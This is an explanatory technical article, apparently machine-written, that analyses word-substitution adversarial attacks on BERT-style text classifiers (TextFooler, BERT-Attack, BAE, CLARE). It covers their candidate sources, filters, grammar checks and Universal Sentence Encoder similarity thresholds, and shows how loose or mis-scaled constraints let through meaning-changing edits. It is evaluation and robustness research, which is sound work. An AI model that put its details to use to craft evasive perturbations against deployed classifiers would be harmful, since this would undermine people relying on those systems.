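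Attacks that use a language model tend to change fewer words. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' test on AG News, CLARE changed 6.1% of the words and BERT-Attack 7.9%, compared with 23.3% for TextFooler. CLARE also succeeded more often than the other two. However, changing fewer words does not necessarily preserve a text's correct label. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to label altered reviews as positive or negative, the participants gave the correct label to 86% of TextFooler's texts but only 55% of CLARE's and BAE's.

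### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee compared candidates from word vectors with candidates from BERT. They took the AG News words that TextFooler had replaced and collected 30 candidates for each word from each source. They used WordNet to sort the candidates into kinds. The table shows the average number of each kind among the 30.

| Kind of candidate | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, word hidden (BAE, CLARE) | BERT, word visible (BERT-Attack) |
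|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, other sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Inflected or derived form | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

For every source, at least 27 of the 30 candidates are not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word. The embeddings give the most synonyms and no antonyms, as expected after counter-fitting. BERT gives more synonyms that fit the word's sense when the word is visible than when it is hidden. This supports the reasoning behind BERT-Attack, but leaving the word visible also produces slightly more antonyms.

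One of the news stories begins with the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". The embeddings' candidates for "team" include "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "equipment" and "computer". Their candidates for "private" include "personal", but also "soldier" and "camera". With "private" hidden, BERT's candidates include "google", "ukrainian" and "donald". TextFooler changed the headline to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline" and replaced the team's "manned rocket" with a "desolate bomb" at the end of the story.

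### Whether WordNet is a fair yardstick

These counts do not show how many candidates a careful editor would accept. WordNet lists only one right-sense synonym for "recommend", so even a perfect source would have to fill the other 29 places with something else. A better test, which Chiang and Lee do not report, would be the share of existing right-sense synonyms that a source finds.

Some words outside WordNet's synonym sets are acceptable replacements in context. When "sets" is left visible in the spaceflight headline, BERT's candidates include "announces", which is not a synonym. Still, "Second Private Team Announces Launch Date" is a natural headline and agrees with the story, which reports that the team has officially announced the date. Chiang and Lee defend their measure by arguing that non-synonyms are less likely to be valid replacements. They acknowledge that no human judges rated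 the words in the last row of the table.

The split between right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms also depends on a program that can misidentify a word's sense. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, PWWS reasonably replaced "nuclear" with "atomic" in a story about enriching uranium. If the program had labeled "nuclear" as referring to the nucleus of a cell, the audit would have counted "atomic" as a wrong-sense synonym. Chiang and Lee don't report how often the program made such mistakes.

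A dictionary synonym can also be a bad replacement. "Laughable" shares a sense with "funny" but can still reverse a review, and Chiang and Lee accept that a synonym with the right sense may not fit the words around it. The true share of acceptable replacements for PWWS could therefore be higher or lower than 20.2%. The audit gives stronger evidence that the sources supply few dictionary synonyms than that almost every candidate is bad.

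### Part-of-speech filters

Attacks rely on filters to remove unsuitable candidates. In TextFooler's AG News texts, 90.9% of 49,510 replacements were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word. The share was almost the same among the unfiltered embedding candidates, at 27.22 out of 30, or 90.7%. The comparison is rough because TextFooler draws on up to 50 candidates and favours those that affect the classifier most, but it suggests that the filters did little to increase the proportion of synonyms.

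The part-of-speech filter uses a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The filter should stop "afford" from replacing "expensive". It can't distinguish "urge" from "commend", since both are verbs, or reject "films" when the sentence needs the singular "film".

Jin and colleagues describe a filter that accepts only replacements with the same part of speech as the original word, but TextAttack's version of TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. That would explain one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's examples, in which TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights" to "This flick citations disparate revel". Morris and colleagues found a similar error in a film review, where "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". The tagger may have mislabeled "grating" as a verb.

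### Word-vector thresholds

Attacks that use embeddings can also require a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum as 0.7 and describe it as a balance between variety and similarity. According to TextAttack, their released code uses 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two vectors instead of about 46. Anyone who runs that code therefore gets a looser attack than the one in the paper. The 2018 genetic attack was stricter, with a minimum of 0.75.

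A threshold helps only if good replacements have higher cosines than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this on the AG News words that TextFooler had replaced. They measured how well a cosine threshold could separate synonyms with the right sense from each of five other kinds of word.

Chiang and Lee score a filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Lowering the threshold increases recall but usually reduces precision. The area summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. A perfect filter scores 1, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for random guessing.

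| Compared with right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

The filter separates antonyms almost perfectly, because counter-fitting has already pushed their vectors apart. It does little better than chance with wrong-sense synonyms, as expected when each word has a single vector for all its senses. The score for inflected and derived forms is below 0.5 because their cosines tend to be higher than those of real synonyms. A stricter threshold would therefore remove "commend" before "recommends".

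The test omits the roughly 90% of candidates that belong to none of WordNet's categories. The random words are not a good substitute for them. A random word usually has little to do with the original, while "appliance" is on the list for "team" because its vector is close to that of "team".

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that raises the minimum cosine to 0.9, tightens the sentence similarity constraint and adds a grammar checker. In Chiang and Lee's count for AG News, the share of replacements that fit none of the categories fell from 90.9% to 42.9% under the stricter attack. Right-sense synonyms rose only from 0.8% to 4.3%. Inflected and derived forms rose from 5.0% to 43.2%, as expected from the cosine scores. In one story, the attack changed "Recall Vote" in the headline to "Recall Voted", and it also changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

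### Grammar checkers

LanguageTool, the grammar checker in Morris and colleagues' attack, should have rejected "Recall Voted". It is an open-source proofreading program with thousands of handwritten rules for English. It also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and a language model to find commonly confused words.

LanguageTool detects many of the errors that attacks introduce. Morris and colleagues found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts had more LanguageTool errors than the originals. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' test on AG News, TextFooler added an average of 1.43 errors per text, compared with 0.25 for BERT-Attack and 0.17 for CLARE.

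Chiang and Lee tested whether LanguageTool catches wrong verb forms. They took 1,039 AG News texts in which it had found no errors and changed verbs by a fixed rule. Verbs such as "misses" lost their ending, past-tense verbs became "-ing" forms, and all other verb forms became third-person singular. One altered story contained "IBM to hires even more new workers" and "plans to has its biggest headcount". On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors. It reported none in the three altered texts printed in the paper, including the one about IBM.

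Not every change made by Chiang and Lee's rule is an error in itself, although they describe the rule as always making a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In a story about the swimmer Michael Phelps, for example, "set a world record" became "sets a world record", which would be correct in a present-tense sentence. The true number of errors is therefore probably somewhat below 4.37 per text. LanguageTool still missed errors as plain as "to hires" and "to has".

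An attack that uses LanguageTool as a filter tends to keep the errors that LanguageTool misses. The search tries many candidates and the filter removes those with errors it can detect, but wrong verb forms remain available. A high word-vector threshold makes this worse because it favours forms of the original word. Because the filter has already removed the errors LanguageTool can detect, a low LanguageTool error count is weak evidence that the attack's output is grammatical.

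## How sentence-encoder similarity is used to accept or reject an edit

Most word-substitution attacks use a sentence encoder to check whether the edited sentence as a whole still means what the original meant, which part-of-speech filters, word-vector thresholds and grammar checkers do not test. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) notes in a comparison of defences that this encoder is usually USE.

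### The Universal Sentence Encoder

*Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents two versions of USE, both of which turn an English text into a vector of 512 numbers.

The more accurate model is a transformer, the same kind of neural network as BERT. For each word, it computes a vector that depends on all the other words and their order. It then adds these vectors and divides the sum by the square root of the text's length.

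The faster model is a deep averaging network. It averages stored vectors for the single words and for each pair of neighbouring words, then passes the average through several layers. The pairs preserve a little of the word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but only the first contains the pair "dog bit". The network's computing time grows in proportion to the text's length, while the transformer's grows with the square of the length.

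Cer and colleagues trained each model on several tasks at once. One task, modelled on an earlier method, was to predict the sentences around a given sentence in running text. Another was to match conversational messages with their replies. The text came from Wikipedia, online news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. The models also learned from labelled examples in SNLI, the entailment dataset that TextFooler later attacked.

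To see whether the vectors reflect meaning, Cer and colleagues used the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. On its 1,379 test pairs, the correlation between similarity scores and human ratings was 0.782 for the transformer and 0.719 for the averaging network, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

These correlations cover pairs that range from unrelated to equivalent. An attack compares a text with a near copy of itself, so all its pairs fall near the top of that range. An encoder that separates paraphrases from unrelated sentences could still be poor at telling a good one-word edit from a bad one, and encoders do score many antonym swaps as highly as synonym swaps.

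The lower correlation probably applies to many experiments. Cer and colleagues first released the averaging network under the name "universal-sentence-encoder", and TextAttack loads a later version with that name unless the user asks for the large model.

### One edit, step by step

Take an invented review of 20 words, the average length in MR: "The script is thin but the cast is so charming that the long middle stretch of the film feels brisk". The attack wants to replace "charming" with "lovely". With the settings that TextAttack uses for TextFooler, the check has four steps:

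1. Cut out 15 words around the edit, before and after the change. The first extract reads "is thin but the cast is so charming that the long middle stretch of the", and the second has "lovely" in place of "charming".
2. Run USE on both extracts to get two vectors, u and v.
3. Compute the similarity of u and v.
4. Accept the edit if the similarity is at least the threshold, and otherwise discard it.

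The similarity in step 3 is not the cosine but a score based on the angle itself. Cer and colleagues define this angular similarity as

sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos θ) / π = 1 − θ / π.

The arccos function turns the cosine back into the angle θ in radians, and π radians are 180 degrees. The score is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 0 for vectors pointing in opposite directions.

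Suppose the two extracts have a cosine of 0.93. The angle is then 0.376 radians, or 21.6 degrees, and the angular similarity is 1 − 0.376/3.142 = 0.88. TextAttack's threshold for TextFooler is about 0.841, so the edit passes and the attack submits the new review to the classifier. If another candidate, "enchanted", gives a cosine of 0.85, the angle is 31.8 degrees and the angular similarity is 0.82, so the attack discards it without querying the classifier.

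Cer and colleagues chose angular similarity because it matched human ratings better, on average, than cosine similarity. Both measures accept and reject the same edits if the threshold is converted, because a smaller angle always means a larger cosine. For example, an angular similarity of 0.841 is equivalent to a cosine of 0.878.

### Three meanings of "ε = 0.5"

Mixing up similarity scales causes problems. Jin and colleagues describe their sentence score as a cosine but don't give a value for the threshold ε. TextAttack's developers found the value 0.5 in the released code, where it could mean three different things.

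| Reading of ε = 0.5 | Rule | Largest angle allowed | Lowest cosine allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | cos θ ≥ 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 |
| Angular similarity | 1 − θ/π ≥ 0.5 | 90° | 0 |
| Angular similarity without the division by π | 1 − θ ≥ 0.5 | 28.6° | 0.878 |

According to a comment in TextAttack, the code follows the last row because its programmers computed the angle in radians and forgot to divide it by π. An edit could therefore turn the sentence vector by at most 0.5 radians. TextAttack reproduces this limit by using the correct formula with a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841.

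Mistakenly leaving out the division by π made the check much stricter. With the intended formula, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted two vectors at right angles. Without the division, those vectors score 1 − 1.571 = −0.571, which is also outside the range of 0 to 1 that Jin and colleagues' definition of Sim requires.

The confusion has carried over into later work. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) and *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) both define USE similarity as a cosine. The 2020 paper calls this consistent with earlier attacks, including TextFooler. That agrees with TextFooler's paper but not with TextAttack's account of TextFooler's code. *SemRoDe* (2024), which trains classifiers to resist word-level attacks, keeps ε = 0.5 but treats it as an angle in radians and converts it to a threshold of 0.84. A smaller ε makes this check stricter, the opposite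 of its effect in Jin and colleagues' formula.

A version of TextFooler built from the paper's description with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore allow an angle of 60 degrees, about twice what the released code allows. Two papers can both report "TextFooler, ε = 0.5" even though their attacks used very different similarity limits.

### How strict other attacks are

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng et al., 2021) lists the thresholds of four attacks as cosines. The table adds two settings from TextAttack and converts all the values to angles.

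| Attack or setting | Lowest cosine allowed | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 0.936 | 21° |
| TextAttack's example attack on Chinese text | 0.9 | 26° |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 29° |
| TextAttack's default for USE | 0.809 | 36° |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 78° |
| PWWS | no check | any |

The TextAttack example for Chinese uses a multilingual version of USE, so its cosines may not be comparable with the others. Scores from different methods are not comparable at all. For example, *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) uses a minimum BERTScore of 0.9, and BERTScore matches the words of the two texts one by one instead of comparing two sentence vectors.

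BERT-Attack's similarity threshold is so low that it hardly restricts the edits, though the attack can change at most 40% of the words. Both BERT-Attack and BAE draw their candidates from a language model, but BAE has the strictest threshold in the table. When Hauser and colleagues ran both attacks against BERT, BERT-Attack succeeded on 79% of AG News texts and 93% of Yelp reviews, compared with 14% and 32% for BAE. The thresholds probably explain much of this gap, but the attacks also choose from different candidates, because only BAE masks the original word before the language model suggests replacements.

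BAE's similarity threshold of 0.936 may come from another mix-up of scales. To three decimal places, it equals 1 − 0.2/π, the angular similarity of two vectors 0.2 radians apart. If someone calculated it as an angular threshold, the intended limit was 11.5 degrees, or a cosine of 0.980. Used as a cosine threshold, 0.936 allows angles of up to 20.6 degrees.

None of these papers shows that readers begin to see a change of meaning at its threshold. Morris and colleagues later used a survey of human readers to choose a threshold, which was much higher than TextFooler's.

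### A 15-word window

TextFooler's check compares 15-word extracts instead of whole texts. According to a copy of the library's code on OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, each extract is centred on the edited word, but shifts when the word is too close to the beginning of the text.

The window makes the check stricter for long texts. A simplified calculation shows how lenient the check would be without it. Suppose a text's vector is the average of its word vectors, which are all equally long and at right angles to each other. If an attack replaces one of n words with an unrelated word, the cosine between the old and new averages is (n − 1)/n. For a 215-word review, the average length in IMDB, the cosine is 214/215 ≈ 0.995. The attack could replace 26 words this way and stay above TextFooler's limit of 0.878.

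In a 15-word window, one unrelated word gives a similarity of 14/15 = 0.933, which passes the threshold, and two give 13/15 = 0.867, which fails. This calculation simplifies USE, whose later layers can give some words far more weight than others, but it shows why a threshold means little without the length of the text it applies to.

A windowed check has the disadvantage of ignoring everything outside the window. In the review above, the window around "charming" ends just before "film feels brisk". A replacement that contradicts a remark 20 words away gets the same score as one that fits the whole text. In a long review, edits more than seven words apart usually fall outside each other's windows, so no single comparison covers all the changes.

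### No check on short texts

If a text has fewer words than the window, TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the vector comparison and gives the edited text a score of 1, which passes any threshold.

The exemption for texts of fewer than 15 words covers many of the texts in the standard experiments. Jin and colleagues' example review about characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" has 12 words, so TextAttack would accept any replacement in it that passed the word-level filters. The average length in MR is 20 words, so many of its sentences must also have fewer than 15.

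The exemption may exist because similarity scores are erratic for very short texts. Jin and colleagues report that similarity measurements became more stable above 10 words. In the simplified calculation, replacing one of eight words gives a cosine of 7/8 = 0.875, just under the limit, so a fixed threshold would reject edits in short sentences that it accepts in longer ones. A lower threshold for short texts would also address this, while still excluding the worst candidates.

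### Comparing with the current text

Jin and colleagues' paper on TextFooler describes the similarity check in two different ways. In the prose, the program measures similarity to the original text. In the pseudocode, it compares each candidate with the text as edited so far, so the third edit is compared with a version that already has two words changed. The pseudocode uses the original only at the end, to choose among several replacements that all fool the classifier.

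A setting in TextAttack controls whether a constraint compares the new text with the original or with the previous version. Sentence encoders compare with the original by default, but TextAttack's implementation of TextFooler compares with the previous version, which matches TextFooler's pseudocode.

With the switch off, each edit has to stay close only to the text just before it, so small changes can add up with no limit on the total distance from the original. TextAttack's version never changes the same word twice, so the sentence vector drifts because several different words change, not because one word passes through a chain of synonyms.

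*Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) quotes USE's developers as saying that angular distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. The total drift therefore can't exceed the sum of the turns made by each edit. If each edit turns the vector by at most 0.5 radians, two edits can turn it by at most 1 radian and three by at most 1.5. The middle columns of the table show this worst case, in which every edit turns the vector in the same direction. The last column assumes that each edit turns it at right angles to the drift so far, so the cosines multiply.

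| Edits | Largest total angle | Lowest cosine with the original | Cosine if the turns are at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6° | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 57.3° | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 85.9° | 0.07 | 0.68 |

TextFooler changes about three words in a typical MR sentence. After three edits that each just pass the check, the final vector could be almost at right angles to the original. This worst case should be rare, because most edits will move the vector by less than the check allows, and they are unlikely to all move it in the same direction. But even in the milder case in the last column, similarity to the original falls below 0.878, the constraint's intended limit, after the second edit.

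Each comparison covers only a 15-word window, so comparing against the original rather than the current text makes a difference only when an earlier edit lies within the same window. TextFooler changes 22% of the words on AG News, so an average window ends up with about three changed words. On IMDB it changes 6%, and the average is about one.

Hauser and colleagues measured how the choice affects the attack. They trained BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, then ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each dataset with three versions of the sentence check. The table gives the attack success rates.

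| Sentence check | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compare with the current text (TextFooler as released) | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compare with the original, same threshold | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The check as released stopped very few attacks, lowering their success rate by less than four percentage points on AG News and less than one on Yelp. When the check compared each edit with the original text instead, at the same threshold, the success rate fell by a further 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues do not say whether their altered version kept the 15-word window, so a change to the window may account for part of the further drop.

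Jin and colleagues' formula counts an edited text as a success only if its similarity to the original is at least ε, which supports the argument that the constraint should compare each edited text with the original. By this formula, many of the texts that the released attack returns are not successes.

### What TextFooler gains without the check

Jin and colleagues tested the constraint themselves by removing it and attacking BERT again. Each cell gives the result with the constraint, then without it.

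| Dataset | After-attack accuracy | USE similarity to the original | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% → 6.2% | 0.65 → 0.58 | 16.7% → 14.8% | 166 → 131 |
| IMDB | 13.6% → 11.2% | 0.86 → 0.82 | 6.1% → 4.0% | 1,134 → 884 |
| SNLI | 4.0% → 3.6% | 0.45 → 0.44 | 18.5% → 18.3% | 60 → 57 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% → 7.9% | 0.57 → 0.56 | 15.2% → 14.5% | 78 → 70 |

The attack gets slighteasier on every dataset without the similarity constraint. On MR, removing the constraint lowers BERT's accuracy by another 5.3 points. This agrees with Hauser and colleagues' finding that the check as released stops few attacks.

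Across their experiments, Jin and colleagues found that average similarity fell almost linearly as the share of changed words rose. That share accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity for the classification datasets and 97% for entailment, so an average USE score adds little to a count of the changed words. In the test on MR, however, removing the constraint lowered the similarity even though the attack changed fewer words. The individual replacements must have been less similar to the originals, at least as USE measures it, so the constraint has some effect on which words the attack picks.

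In one example from Jin and colleagues, the attack edited "like a south of the border melrose place", replacing "place" with "spot" when the similarity constraint was used and with "mise" when it wasn't. In another, "their computer animated faces are very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "affective" with the constraint and "diction" without it. "Affective" is an odd word there, but "diction" makes no sense.

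### Why the check matters least for entailment

On SNLI, removing the similarity constraint changed almost nothing. Accuracy after the attack was already down to 4.0%, so it could not fall much further. Similarity could have fallen more, but it went only from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, writing that entailment sentences generally have fewer than 20 words and that USE is less sensitive to changes of meaning in such short texts.

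Another possible cause is that the program never checked most of these texts. The average SNLI text has eight words and the average MultiNLI text eleven, both below the 15-word window. These averages appear to count only the hypothesis, the sentence in each pair that the attack edits. If TextFooler's original program exempts short texts, as TextAttack's version does, removing the constraint would not affect most SNLI attacks. This is an inference from TextAttack's settings, and only the original code could confirm it.

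The similarity scores give the inference some support. An encoder insensitive to changes in short texts would give them high scores, but SNLI's average of 0.45 is the lowest in the table. It is also below TextFooler's limit, whether that limit is expressed as a cosine (0.878), as an angular similarity (0.841) or in the version without the division by π (0.5). Many of the accepted texts must therefore have fallen short of the limit when compared with the original. Drift could explain some of these, but not the texts with a single edit, and the attack changed only about one and a half words in an average SNLI text.

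The two examples from MR, however, suggest that the program does apply the similarity check to texts with fewer than 15 words. One has eight words and the other seven, yet switching the constraint off changed which replacement the attack picked in both. That should not have happened if the program had skipped the check.

Both observations can be true if the program uses similarity twice. In the pseudocode, it first discards candidates below the threshold, then picks the most similar of those that fool the classifier. An exemption for short texts could switch off only the threshold, while Jin and colleagues' test may have removed both uses. In that case, the program chose "spot" over "mise" because "spot" ranked higher in similarity, not because "mise" failed the threshold. Running the attack with the threshold enforced on hypotheses of fewer than 15 words could test the two explanations.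 A sharp fall in the success rate would favor the skipped check, while little change would mean Jin and colleagues are probably right about the encoder.

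## Why sentence encoders accept edits that change the meaning

Even when an attack checks every edit, the encoder can give a high score to a sentence with a different meaning. John Morris gives an example in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the hypothesis, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. An edit changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down". The entailment classifier labelled the original pair correctly, and it correctly labels the edited pair a contradiction with 99.9% confidence. USE gives the two hypotheses a cosine similarity of 0.93, so an attack with TextFooler's minimum of 0.878 would accept the edit and count the classifier's correct answer as a mistake.

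### Opposites occur in similar contexts

Like ordinary word vectors, encoders learn from the contexts in which words occur, so opposites such as "sitting" and "standing" get similar vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes encoders' trouble with negation to this training. Counter-fitting corrects the word vectors that TextFooler uses to find candidates, but USE has its own word vectors, which counter-fitting leaves unchanged.

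Training USE to predict neighbouring sentences probably adds to the problem. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" can both come before a remark about the acting, so this task does little to separate their embeddings. USE is also trained on SNLI, which should help separate them because many of its sentence pairs are contradictions.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points to another possible cause, the human ratings that researchers use to evaluate encoders. On the STS Benchmark's scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.6 means two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. That description arguably fits "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". Cao argues that the scale mainly reflects whether two texts share a topic, so an encoder can agree well with the ratings and still place a negated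 sentence close to the original.

### One word among many

The length of a text also matters. The simplified encoder in the last section averages the vectors of unrelated words, so changing one of n words to another unrelated word gives a cosine of (n − 1)/n. More generally, let every word vector have length 1, and let c be the cosine between the old word and the new one. (The new word is unrelated to the rest of the text.) The n − 1 unchanged words contribute n − 1 to the dot product of the two summed vectors, and the replaced word contributes c. Each sum has length √n, so

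cos θ = (n − 1 + c) / n.

The last two columns of the table use invented values of c, 0.8 for an opposite and 0.9 for a synonym.

| Words in the text | Unrelated word (c = 0) | Opposite (c = 0.8) | Synonym (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The similarity scores for swapping in an opposite and swapping in a synonym differ by 0.1/n, where n is the number of words in the text. The difference is 0.02 in a five-word text and 0.002 in a 50-word text. In the longer text, even swapping in an unrelated word gives a score of 0.98.

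The score of 0.93 for "Two women are standing down" is high mostly because opposites have similar vectors. The sentence has only five words, so two unrelated replacements would lower the score to 3/5 = 0.6. To reach 0.93, the pairs "men"/"women" and "sitting"/"standing" would need an average cosine of about 0.83.

Inserting words has a similar effect. With the averaging encoder, adding k unrelated words to a text of n words gives a cosine of √(n/(n + k)) with the original. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word example that begins "However, additional funding may be available in Fiscal Year 2001". With the SONAR encoder, changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The averaging encoder puts the two edits in the same order if the negation adds only the word "not". Adding two words gives √(44/46) = 0.978 and adding one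 gives √(44/45) = 0.989, so the negation scores higher because it adds fewer words.

Real encoders do more than average word vectors, and training could make "not" rotate the sentence vector much more than "the" does. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much length matters in practice.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent encoders by giving each one a non-English text and two English versions, one faithful and one with an altered meaning. An encoder passed if it scored the faithful version as closer to the original. Accuracy was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one collection and 16.0% lower in another, although the altered version never differed from the faithful one in more than one sentence. These figures are averages over many languages, including some that the encoders handle poorly, so the drop for English alone may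 be different.

### How USE scores synonyms and antonyms

Chiang and Lee tested how USE scores the kinds of edit that attacks make. They took AG News texts that TextFooler had altered and identified the words it had replaced. Starting from the original text, they replaced one of these words, then two, and so on, in random order. They went up to ten replacements, close to the average of about nine that TextFooler makes per text in this dataset.

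In each run, Chiang and Lee used only one kind of replacement: synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence, synonyms for its other senses, antonyms, inflected or derived forms, random common words or random rare words. After each replacement, they compared the 15 words around it with the same part of the original text.

USE's average similarity scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms, although a good filter would score antonyms lower. Synonyms scored equally high whether or not they matched the original word's sense. Inflected and derived forms scored highest, even though they often make a sentence ungrammatical. Even with random common words, the average stayed roughly above 0.80.

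USE was therefore less sensitive to these random words than the averaging encoder would be. Ten replacements in a 39-word text put about four in a typical 15-word window, and four unrelated words would lower the averaging encoder's score to 11/15, or 0.73. The difference may be partly because the random words came from other news stories, so they were not completely unrelated.

The scores also varied widely around their averages. Those for different kinds of replacement overlapped heavily, after one replacement and after eight, so no threshold could keep the right-sense synonyms and exclude the rest. Comparing whole texts instead of 15-word windows raised the scores but didn't help to separate the kinds of replacement.

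Chiang and Lee repeated the test with four other encoders. Two small models fine-tuned on the STS Benchmark, one based on DistilBERT and one on DistilRoBERTa, gave antonyms lower average scores than synonyms. Two general-purpose encoders, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, behaved much like USE, even though all-mpnet-base-v2 was the best encoder in its software library at the time. The DistilBERT model's scores still didn't reliably separate right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones, and its distributors had marked it as outdated because it produced poor sentence vectors.

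The better results after training on the STS Benchmark are hard to reconcile with Cao's explanation. If human raters ignored contradictions, training on their ratings should not help an encoder detect antonyms. The raters may have given contradictory sentences somewhat lower scores, even if shared topic mattered more.

No human judged the altered texts in this test. Its antonyms came from WordNet regardless of the word's sense in the sentence, so some of them may not have reversed the meaning.

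### Second-order adversarial examples

If an edit changes a text's meaning, the classifier need not keep its old label. Morris argues that the similarity model enforcing the constraint is then wrong to accept the edit, and calls such an edit a second-order adversarial example, whatever the classifier does. In a first-order adversarial example, the similarity model correctly accepts the edit and the classifier mislabels the result.

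To find second-order examples, Morris attacks the similarity model directly. With S for that model and γ for a minimum number of changed words, the attack succeeds if

S(x, x_adv) ≥ ε and x_adv differs from x in at least γ words.

The attack replaces words with their WordNet antonyms to change the meaning as much as possible. It never changes stop words or the same word twice. It also uses the language model GPT-2 to reject antonyms that don't fit, meaning those less than about a seventh as probable as the original word. Few combinations of antonyms pass these tests, so the attack keeps several partly edited texts instead of only the best one.

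The example about the two men has two swaps, but the experiments required three. One film review began "however it may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" and continued "young science fiction fans will stomp away in disgust". The attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and USE gave the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.92.

Morris used this attack to compare USE with BERTScore. BERTScore computes a vector for each word in its context, compares every word of one text with every word of the other, and combines the scores of the best matches.

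The two models' scores are not comparable at a single ε, so Morris varied ε and plotted a constraint robustness curve for each model. At each value, he ran two attacks. One replaced words with WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier, with S as the similarity constraint. The other was the antonym attack on S itself. The curve plots the synonym attack's success rate against the antonym attack's. As ε falls, both attacks succeed more often, and a good constraint lets through many synonym edits before it lets through many antonym edits.

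The summary score, ACCS (Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic), is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two highest success rates, and a higher score is better. For example, if the area is 0.105 and the highest success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

Morris calculated ACCS for three classifiers on each of three datasets. The SST-2 dataset contains short extracts from film reviews, and the ALBERT classifier is a smaller variant of BERT. Each cell gives the score for USE, then for BERTScore.

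| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.730, 0.590 | 0.678, 0.569 | 0.721, 0.575 |
| SST-2 | 0.423, 0.290 | 0.464, 0.407 | 0.511, 0.405 |
| MR | 0.383, 0.382 | 0.427, 0.388 | 0.466, 0.448 |

USE scored higher than BERTScore in all nine settings. Morris concludes that USE is effective as a constraint and BERTScore is nearly useless, but adds that neither scored especially high. He also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any threshold, which suggests that most successful attacks expose real mistakes by the classifier.

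### How much ACCS proves

Each attack used only 100 texts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The difference between 0.383 and 0.382 is therefore too small to be meaningful. The nine settings are also not independent tests, because the antonym attack never uses the classifier, so within a dataset only the synonym attack depends on which classifier is attacked.

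The baseline for judging a score of 0.383 is also unclear. Morris gives 0 as the score of a naive constraint, but a constraint that gave every pair the same similarity score would get 0.5. Both attacks would go from no successes to their maximum at a single threshold, so the curve would have only two points, and the area under a straight line between them would be 0.5 after the adjustment. By that standard, USE did worse than a useless constraint in five of the six film-review settings.

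Second-order examples may be rare partly because suitable antonyms are scarce. A typical SNLI hypothesis has eight words, and many sentences that short have fewer than three words with suitable antonyms. The antonym attack fails on these sentences even if the similarity model would have accepted any change. ACCS adjusts for this by dividing by the highest success rate, but the comparison of first-order and second-order counts does not.

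Nobody checked by hand that the synonym edits kept the meaning or that the antonym edits changed it. WordNet often supplies synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so some of the supposed first-order examples may be second-order. Antonyms can also cancel out. "Few people disliked the film" becomes "Many people liked the film" after two swaps, and the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. Swapping in three antonyms usually changes a sentence's meaning, but the attack always counts it as a change.

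Morris's own tests on paraphrases give a different ranking. He scored them with the ordinary AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
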